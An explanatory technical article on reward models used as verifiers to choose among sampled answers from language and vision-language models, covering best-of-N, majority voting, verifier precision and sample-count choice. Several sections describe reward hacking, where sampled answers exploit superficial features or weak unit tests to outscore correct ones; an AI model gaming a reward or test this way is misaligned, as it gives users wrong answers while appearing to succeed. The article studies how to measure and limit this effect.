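# Reward models as verifiers for choosing among sampled answers at test time

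## Sampling several answers and choosing one

A language model, or a vision-language model that takes in an image along with the question, will often give different answers when run many times on the same question. A common way to choose among them is to have a second model, called a verifier, score each answer without access to the correct one. The system then returns the answer with the highest score. This method does not require retraining the model that writes the answers, but it takes extra computation at test time, meaning when the model is used. The result depends heavily on how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones.

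Researchers developed most of this method on text, chiefly school and competition mathematics, and began applying it to images in late 2024. Charts, diagrams and photographs add a source of error that word problems lack, because the model can misread the picture before it starts reasoning.

### Why one model gives different answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software draws one token at random from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ at the first uncertain token, which changes the probabilities for every token after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in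 *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 to get varied lines of reasoning from one model.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order can slightly change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Systems that sample many answers instead raise the temperature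 to make the answers vary.

### Generators, verifiers and two ways of choosing

The model that produces the candidate answers is the generator. Its pass rate on a question, also called pass@1, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N samples is correct. If the pass rate is p and the samples are independent, coverage equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one correct answer in five samples. Coverage limits how often a system can return a correct answer, because no selection method can choose one that was not sampled. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage from precision, which is how often a system can identify the correct samples, and a system needs both.

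A verifier is any model or procedure that scores or accepts candidate answers without seeing the correct answer. For some tasks, the verifier can be ordinary software, such as unit tests for program code or proof checkers for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues point out that in those settings, higher coverage leads directly to more solved problems. Most questions about a chart or a photograph have no such program, so the verifier is usually a reward model, which is a model trained or prompted to give an answer a score representing its quality.

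Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to get a single number out of a language model. Developers remove the final layer of a pretrained model, which produces next-token probabilities, and attach a small component that outputs one score. The score is r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where x is the question, y is the answer, φ(x, y) is the model's internal summary of the pair (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and η is a list of learned weights. Reward models are best known for their use in training chatbots, where they learn from people's choices between two responses. These choices determine only the differences between scores, which is enough for choosing among answers to one question, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A more serious problem is that people may prefer a wrong answer, so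 developers of verifiers for mathematics have tended to train on labels of correct and incorrect instead.

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no reward model. It returns the most common final answer among the N samples, regardless of the reasoning behind each. Wang and colleagues proposed it because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a vote among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires final answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

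They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the generator had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. This helps explain why other groups had trained separate models to rank solutions. But a trained ranker can also make results worse. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where a reward model is noisy or takes too much compute to run.

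AI companies have used both methods. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists majority voting, checking by a second copy of the model, and a learned scoring function as ways to choose among samples. With computation equal to 256 samples and a learned scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept improving past the point where voting levelled off. Anthropic did not offer the method in the product it released at the time.

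### One chart question, five answers

An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree. A bar chart shows a museum's monthly visitors in thousands. The vertical axis is labelled every 10 from 0 to 50, with an unlabelled gridline halfway between labels. The March bar reaches 25 and the June bar reaches 45. A generator is asked how many thousand more people visited in June than in March, and the correct answer is 20. The generator answers five times, and a reward model scores each answer between 0 and 1.

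| Sample | March bar read as | June bar read as | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 0.61 |

Best-of-N returns sample 2, which has the correct answer, 20. Majority voting returns the wrong answer, 25, because three samples missed the same unlabelled gridline and all answered 25. The margin for best-of-N is small, though. If the reward model had given sample 1 a score of 0.85, best-of-N would also have returned 25.

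The wrong answers also contain different kinds of errors. Sample 4 reads both bars correctly but subtracts incorrectly, so a reader can catch the mistake without looking at the chart. Samples 1, 3 and 5 misread the chart but subtract correctly. Their text shows no error, so a verifier that ignored the image would have no basis for ranking them below sample 2.

An outcome reward model scores whole answers, as in the table. A process reward model scores each step, and the step scores are then combined into one number. For sample 4, such a model might give 0.95 to each of the two readings and 0.10 to the subtraction. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct, which here gives 0.09. Averaging the same scores gives 0.67, which is high for an answer whose last step is wrong.

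### A short history of verifiers

The use of trained verifiers to choose among sampled answers goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that also introduced the GSM8K dataset of school math problems. The team trained a generator on these problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final number. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A generator with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The team estimated that using the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model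 size.

Cobbe and colleagues justified the approach by arguing that checking a solution is simpler than producing one. Consistent with this, a large generator with a small verifier did clearly better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the verifier apparently did not need to be as large as the generator. But they suggested a different explanation for this result, which was that the verifiers may often have relied on coarse signs of quality in a given generator's solutions instead of checking them thoroughly.

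Labels based on the final number also count a solution as good when it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps across 75,000 solutions. They kept the generator fixed and measured each reward model by the accuracy of the answers it selected, a test that later image studies also use. With the reward model trained on step labels, the system solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. The reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting.

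*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares training a larger model with using more computation on each question with a smaller one. It divides the problem into a proposer, which generates candidate answers, and a verifier, which chooses among them. At equal total computation, a small model with extra test-time computation could outperform a model about 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. On the hardest questions, extra samples helped very little, and more training was the better use of computation. The experiments covered only one family of models on competition mathematics. They also required special training, because the researchers found that models of the time could not verify or revise such solutions well when simply asked. They expected greater scale and more suitable training data to make later models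 better at both.

Verifiers have since become more elaborate. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes a progression from models that only output a score, to process reward models, to generative verifiers, which write out their checking before giving a verdict.

The move to images began with models such as *LLaVA-Critic* (2024), a vision-language model trained to evaluate other models' answers. In tests that asked for the better of two answers, its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.689, against 0.550 for LLaVA-OV-7B, a general model of the same size. Two months later, *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (2024) used a learned scorer to steer a model as it described an image, and reported more detailed descriptions with fewer invented objects or features.

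*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) brought the form of best-of-N used for mathematics to visual reasoning. Its process reward model, choosing among eight answers, raised the average score of InternVL2.5-78B, a strong open model, by 5.9 points across seven benchmarks. Existing open vision-language models brought only marginal gains when used as judges in the same way. Wang, Gao and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of examples of criticism in those models' training data, which is plausible and fits the LLaVA-Critic result.

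### What an image adds

*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides answering a visual question into perception, alignment and reasoning. Perception recovers the facts from the picture, such as the height of a bar or the lines in a figure. Alignment connects those facts to the words and symbols of the problem. Reasoning does the arithmetic or logic. A perception error, such as a misread scale, often carries through the other two stages.

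Such errors can be very small. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that models generally identified a measuring instrument, its units and its pointer, but then misjudged the pointer's position by a single minor tick, which is enough to turn 4.4 amperes into 4.5. It also found cases where two mistakes cancelled out and produced the correct number. Labels based on final answers would train a verifier to accept such responses.

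Perception accounts for a large share of failures in newer models too. *DataVista* (2026) examined 120 wrong answers from Gemini-3.1-Pro about videos that present data, and classed 47.5% as perceptual errors, 10% as misunderstandings of the instructions, and the rest as reasoning errors. These proportions come from one model on one kind of material and will surely differ elsewhere.

A model that passes separate tests of chart reading and problem solving may still misread the chart in a particular answer, so a verifier has to compare that answer with the image. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 443 human-written chart questions in three ways. In one the model only listed the facts it needed from the chart, in another it solved the question from a correct list of facts without the chart, and in the third it answered directly from the chart.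 For Qwen2.5, 23.0% of the errors in direct answers came on questions where the model had succeeded at both separate tasks. For Molmo, the figure was 13.3%.

Several newer verifiers aim to do this. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) names two step-level models that have superseded VisualPRM, one of which separates perception errors from reasoning errors. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from training on perception labels. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a verifier that checks an answer's claims about the image one at a time.

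But a verifier that looks at the image can also misread it, so the choice of verifier matters. The strongest vision-language model available may not be the best choice, even though the abilities that let it read a chart and solve a problem should also help it recognise a good solution. *VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which stronger models were better judges of whole answers, but in its own tests of step-by-step scoring, skill at answering had almost no correlation with skill at judging. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, judged poorly under both kinds of scoring. The question needs a more careful test, because the comparison covered only a handful of models and GPT-4o was scoring its own answers, which makes a general weakness at judging hard to separate from leniency toward its own work.

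## How accuracy changes with the number of samples

With a perfect verifier, accuracy would equal coverage, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. Coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the pass rate, so the chance of having no correct answer shrinks exponentially as N grows. At a pass rate of 40%, coverage is 92% with five samples and 99.4% with ten. Even at a pass rate of 1%, about 300 samples give 95% coverage.

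These figures describe a single question, and the average over many questions can be much lower. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly in 80% of samples and the other half in none. Its average pass rate is also 0.4, but its coverage can never exceed 50%.

In formal mathematics, a proof checker is nearly a perfect verifier because it never accepts a wrong proof. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a verifier that rejects some correct answers does limited damage, since the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts one. More sampling cannot fix the errors caused by a verifier that accepts wrong answers. The controlled experiments on this problem use text tasks, mostly mathematics and programming, but the formulas apply equally to questions about images.

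### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some verifiers only accept or reject an answer. In rejection sampling, the system samples answers one at a time and returns the first one such a verifier accepts. The verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Take a generator with a pass rate of 0.4 and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Of 1,000 sampled answers, 400 are correct, and the verifier accepts 360 of them. It also accepts 180 of the 600 wrong answers. That makes 540 accepted answers, of which 360, or 67%, are correct. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

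accuracy of accepted answers = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

This quantity is the verifier's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the precision minus the generator's pass rate. Here the gain is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27.

Resampling cannot raise accuracy above 67% in this example. The same generator produces every answer and the same verifier checks it, so an answer that passes on the tenth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Extra attempts only reduce the chance that the verifier accepts nothing. The table assumes the system returns its last answer if the verifier rejects them all.

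| Maximum attempts | Coverage | Accuracy with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |

In terms of odds, the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 here, so odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1. Reducing false positives helps much more in this case than catching the last few correct answers. Halving the FPR to 0.15 raises the limit to 80%, while raising the TPR to 1 only brings it to 69%. The limit also depends on the pass rate, and with a pass rate of 0.1 the original verifier would reach only 25%.

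To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues used the same 12 small language models as generators and verifiers, testing them in pairs with up to ten attempts per question. The gain they calculated from a single round of verification correlated with the improvement from actual resampling. The correlation was stronger at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula describes the limit of many attempts. Developers can therefore use verifier gain to compare pairs of models with little compute. Comparing pairs is useful because both of the verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers.

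Precision predicts the size of the gain less reliably than the ranking, because it pools questions of different difficulty. The generator described earlier gets half the questions right 80% of the time and the rest never. With the same verifier, precision across all its answers is still 67%. But resampling continues until every question has an accepted answer, including those the generator cannot solve. Accuracy is then 92% on the solvable half and zero on the other, for an average of 46%.

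### False positives from weak unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues studied this problem in programming. They used the unit tests from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs through the far more extensive tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which were correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

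Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some models' passing programs were wrong so often that even unlimited resampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Bayes' rule partly explains why weaker models did worse. When a model writes fewer correct programs, a smaller share of its passing programs are correct, even if wrong programs pass at the same rate. Stroebl and colleagues also speculated that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests.

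They then calculated how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and the score was zero if no program passed. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for computing time. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama models in the main comparison. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

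This result depends heavily on the penalty and on whether the system can decline to answer. If it must answer every question, and its verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, accuracy levels off with more samples but does not fall. Some model families, including Code Llama, had much higher optimal numbers of samples when the penalty was low, and the team could not explain why.

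### Verifiers that give scores

Best-of-N with a reward model works like an accept-or-reject verifier whose standard rises with N, because the chosen answer has to outscore all the other samples. If the reward model is reliable on typical answers but unreliable on the answers it scores highest, more samples can reduce accuracy.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses how accuracy changes with the number of samples, N, for questions with right and wrong answers. If each sample is correct with probability p, about Np samples are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. When N is large, both scores come from the upper tails of their distributions, so the outcome depends on which tail extends further.

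With two samples, the reward model's choice affects accuracy only if one answer is correct and the other is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. If a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one with probability q, then going from one sample to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so accuracy rises if q is above one half. But whether q is above one half doesn't determine whether the very highest scores go to correct or wrong answers. Yano and colleagues identify four possible patterns. The table shows them and the conditions that produce each one when the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers are both normally distributed.

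| Higher average score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward zero |

Spread here means the standard deviation. If the spreads are equal, the outcome depends on the averages. Even when accuracy rises toward 100%, it rises much more slowly than coverage, because the highest-scoring correct answer has to outscore every wrong answer, and the top score among wrong answers also rises as more samples are drawn.

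The third pattern is the most troublesome, because a test with a few samples would suggest that the reward model works well. It arises because the highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus the spread times √(2 ln n). The advantage of correct answers in the mean stays fixed, while the advantage of wrong answers in spread counts for more as n grows. Setting the two maximum scores equal gives the point where wrong answers catch up:

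n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 × (spread gap)²))

With a mean gap of 1, n* is e² (about 7) if the spread gap is 0.5 and e⁸ (about 3,000) if it is 0.25. A modest change in the reward model can therefore determine whether overuse becomes a problem within a handful of samples or only after thousands.

The formula gives a rough scale, not the number of samples that maximises accuracy. It keeps only the largest term in the approximation and ignores the pass rate. It is also least accurate when n is small, so the value of 7 mainly indicates that accuracy starts to fall after a small number of samples. In simulations with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the observed peak.

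### What real reward models do

For a more realistic test, Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score answers that Brown and colleagues had collected for a large set of mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. They report average scores for 18 combinations of reward model, generator and benchmark. Correct answers had the higher average in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both were true in 71% of individual cases. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy in all of those cases would eventually collapse as the number of samples grew.

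Overall accuracy still kept rising as the number of samples grew. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192, and three other reward models showed the same trend. On the problems that the team classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%, but gains on other problems outweighed those losses.

At least two things could explain why the collapse was not more widespread. For many problems, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 samples. Real scores were also often not normally distributed. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail for all six reward models, so some of their extra variance came from very low scores, which don't get an answer chosen. This suggests that developers should look at the top of the score distribution directly, because variance alone can be misleading.

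### Overoptimisation

Researchers call it reward overoptimisation or reward hacking when the selected answer's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. The idea predates the recent work on best-of-N. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Leo Gao and colleagues examined how optimising against a stand-in reward model can degrade true performance.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the pattern on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 questions from three generators and scored them with OASST-RM-2.1, a small open reward model. The average score of the selected answer rose steadily with N, but accuracy peaked and then declined, which a developer could not have detected from the scores alone.

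Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of samples grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) also used an OASST reward model, with answers generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to unusual answers, absent from the reward model's training data, that score well because of formatting or other superficial features.

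*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how common the exploit is in the generator's answers and how many samples the system draws. If one answer in 1,000 has a feature that fools the reward model, such an answer will appear less than 1% of the time among eight samples, the number used in the VisualPRM experiments on images. Among 512 samples, it will appear 40% of the time.

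Still, performance can decline even at a small N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which performance declined beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were noisy. The quality of the reward model seems to matter a great deal. The steepest declines came with small reward models, while results with the newer and mostly larger ones that Yano and colleagues tabulated kept improving overall into the thousands of samples. These studies used different generators and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

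### Is best-of-N the best way to choose?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that another method can make better use of the same samples and reward model than best-of-N, which is prone to overoptimisation. They judge a method by the average true quality of the answers it returns (its expected reward) and the reward model by its mean squared error on the generator's typical answers.

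There is a proof that no method can fully overcome a flawed reward model. In the worst case, any method falls short of an ideal system by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C measures how much more often the ideal system would produce its preferred answers than the generator does. If C is 16 and ε² is 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.10 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

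Best-of-N can match this limit, but only with a well-chosen N and under the strict condition that no answer is too much more common in the ideal system than in the generator. Its performance also gets worse once N passes a threshold. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses the generator's probabilities to avoid moving too far toward answers the generator rarely produces. They prove that this method is optimal by their measure and that drawing more samples does not make it worse.

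Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting as half. They judge the reward model by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

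They argue for the change because developers usually train reward models on comparisons and often have no true numerical reward to measure against. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error, even though best-of-N would still choose the same answers. However, win rate ignores how much better one answer is than another, so a rare answer of enormous value can greatly affect expected reward while barely changing the win rate. The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which measure suits a given use.

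For questions with right and wrong answers, most of this disagreement disappears. If the generator's pass rate is p and the selected answers have accuracy a, the win rate is ½ + (a − p)/2, so accuracy and win rate rise together. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is also optimal in this setting under Huang and colleagues' analysis, and that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the more complicated alternative or matched it with fewer samples. But both papers find that too large an N can make results worse, so a developer still has to choose N carefully or change the selection rule.

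### Changing the selection rule

Sriraman and Block suggest a simple change to best-of-N. The system draws N samples and picks one at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. With M = 8 and 512 samples, it would choose among the 64 highest-scoring answers. This keeps the selection pressure at roughly the level of best-of-8 no matter how many samples the system draws. Extra samples only make the cut-off more precise. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

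Other methods, known as pessimism, lower the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu and colleagues train a small network on typical answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from its score. At 512 samples, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%.

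The results on other tasks are harder to interpret. The small network had trained only on GSM8K, yet the penalty also raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error raised it further, to 22.1%. This suggests that using the reward model lowered accuracy on those tasks at high N, and that the penalty reduced this harm but could not make up for the reward model's inability to identify good answers.

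Ichihara and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such penalties. They study a version of best-of-N that subtracts a penalty for departing from the generator's usual behaviour. They show that, when the rule can choose answers at random, this is equivalent to optimising for the worst case within a limited set of possible reward-model errors. A larger penalty protects against larger errors but makes the system less likely to choose an unusual but correct answer.

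### Choosing the number of samples

Another option is to stop sampling before the reward model's errors start to lower accuracy. Yano and colleagues propose a method that does this without being given the correct answers. As scores come in for a question, it fits two normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, the method estimates n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples. It always draws at least 32 because the approximation is poor with fewer.

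With a budget of 8,192 samples, the method reduced computation by 21% to 32% for four reward models, at about the same overall accuracy. It only partly corrected reward hacking. On the affected problems, it raised accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 4.9% to 8.6%, but stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.7%. The method also relies on correct answers scoring higher on average, which was untrue in 11% of cases.

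Schweisthal and colleagues instead choose N from past data. They consider a company that has recorded one answer per question, with feedback on whether it was correct, and can draw more samples from the same generator. Their method uses the fact that best-of-N favours answers according to their rank. If a fraction F of the generator's answers score lower than a given answer, best-of-N returns that answer about N · F^(N−1) times as often as the generator does. With N = 8, this factor is 3.8 for an answer at the 90th percentile and 0.06 for a median answer. Weighting the recorded results by these factors gives an estimate of accuracy at each N, which the team refines with a model that predicts correctness from the score.

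The company can then pick the N with the highest estimated accuracy. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample for each N, then pick the N with the highest bound, or use one sample if no bound is above zero. With enough data, this rule has a high probability of not reducing average accuracy below that of a single sample. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B as the generator and OASST as the reward model, both rules did much better than always using 256 samples, and the cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices.

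Accuracy at large N is still hard to estimate this way, because almost all the weight falls on the few recorded answers with the highest ranks. Even with 3,973 recorded answers, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy at N = 256 with OASST were 23 to 36 percentage points wide and contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time. If a developer has an answer key, it is simpler to generate a large pool of answers to test questions, mark them all, and calculate best-of-N accuracy directly at each N.

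## Verifiers that score a whole answer

How well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones depends on its design and training. Verifiers that judge a whole answer come in three forms. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A general vision-language model can be prompted to grade answers. A generative verifier is trained to write a critique before it gives a verdict.

### Scalar reward models

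A scalar reward model for images works like the text version described earlier. It replaces a vision-language model's output layer with a small scoring component called the reward head. The network reads the image, question and answer in one pass, and the head computes the score from the network's internal state. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the state at the last token of the answer, while *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) averages the states of all tokens. Both teams trained the language part and the head but left the image encoder unchanged, so the verifier probably also misses any detail that the original encoder misses.

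The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the loss −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), averaged over all pairs, where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ is the score of the rejected one.

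In the museum chart example, the correct answer of 20 is the preferred answer and 25 is the rejected one. If the model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. With the right order and a gap of 3, the loss is 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about 15 times as large for the pair in the wrong order as for the pair with a gap of 3.

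The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so a developer who wants to reject every answer below some score has to find the threshold separately. The loss also treats all pairs alike, whether the rejected answer is wrong or just badly phrased.

Zang and colleagues trained IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, without pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that it would not learn to equate length with quality. They tested this filter by training a chat model against versions of the reward model with and without it. Without the filter, the chat model's average answer grew from 274 to 361 tokens, and its scores rose on all four open-ended benchmarks. The researchers attributed the higher scores to the benchmarks' grading models, which tend to favour long answers, and kept the filter.

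They also tested the reward model in best-of-N, choosing among four answers per question from the chat model. The score rose from 74.6 to 77.7 on WildVision, a set of real user requests about images, and from 84.0 to 87.3 on MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The average answer grew by only nine tokens, so length explains little of the gain. But models such as GPT-4o graded these answers, and GPT-4o had also labelled part of the reward model's training data, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences the reward model shares with the graders rather than better answers.

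In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the design choices one at a time, mostly with 200,000 training pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A reward head with a single layer gave 71.2% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 problems in which the verifier must identify the better of two answers. Two layers with a smooth nonlinear function between them gave 76.5%, three layers gave 71.4% and five gave 73.5%. This erratic pattern suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, another remedy for length bias, brought no improvement. Larger models were only slightly more accurate, averaging 77.9% on three image benchmarks with 3 billion parameters, 80.2% with 7 billion and 81.1% with 32 billion.

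### General models prompted to grade

A general vision-language model can serve as a verifier without further training. The prompt contains the image, the question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The model outputs a score, a choice between two answers, or "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is correct. In the last case, the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" can be used as the score, which allows much finer distinctions than the word alone.

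Small open models judged answers poorly when prompted to do so in 2025. When Wang, Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to grade VL-RewardBench, it scored 48.0%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zang and colleagues found that prompted models often rated the two answers as tied on the benchmark's general questions, which helps explain how a model can score below 50%. Scalar models avoid this problem because they almost never give two answers identical scores.

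Skywork-VL Reward, the same Qwen model converted to a scalar verifier, reached 73.1%. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 80.0% on pairs that test for invented image content, and from 43.4% to 66.0% on general requests, but fell slightly on reasoning problems, from 63.0% to 61.0%. Preference training apparently made the model better at detecting false descriptions and more likely to pick one answer, but no better at checking an argument.

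In one BaseReward experiment, the model wrote only "1" or "2" to indicate the better answer, both before and after training. Training on 200,000 pairs raised its average over the three VL-RewardBench categories from 53.1% to 73.1%. Most of the weakness of prompted grading in models of that size therefore came from a lack of training in judging, not from having to express the verdict in words.

### Verifiers that write a critique first

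In *VL-GenRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that judges one answer at a time. It reads the image, the question and the answer, writes a critique, and then outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether the answer is high quality. The first stage of training used 10,000 samples, with critiques written by a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B. In each later round, the verifier wrote several critiques of good and bad answers to about 5,000 new samples. The team then trained it only on the critiques that led to a clear gap between the scores of the good and the bad answer.

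The kind of written reasoning made a large difference. With no written reasoning, the verifier scored 67.3% on VL-RewardBench. Training it on step-by-step explanations of why an answer was good or bad lowered its score to 57.0%. Training it on critiques that named only crucial and obvious errors raised the score to 70.9%, and two further rounds brought it to 72.6%. The long explanations gave the larger model more opportunities to invent details, and Zhang, Miao and colleagues think the verifier learned to repeat such mistakes.

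They then used the verifier to choose among 16 answers on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. The table shows the change in score compared with no reranking.

| Generator | Scalar model | Yes/No verdict without critique | VL-GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | −2.7 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | −4.7 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
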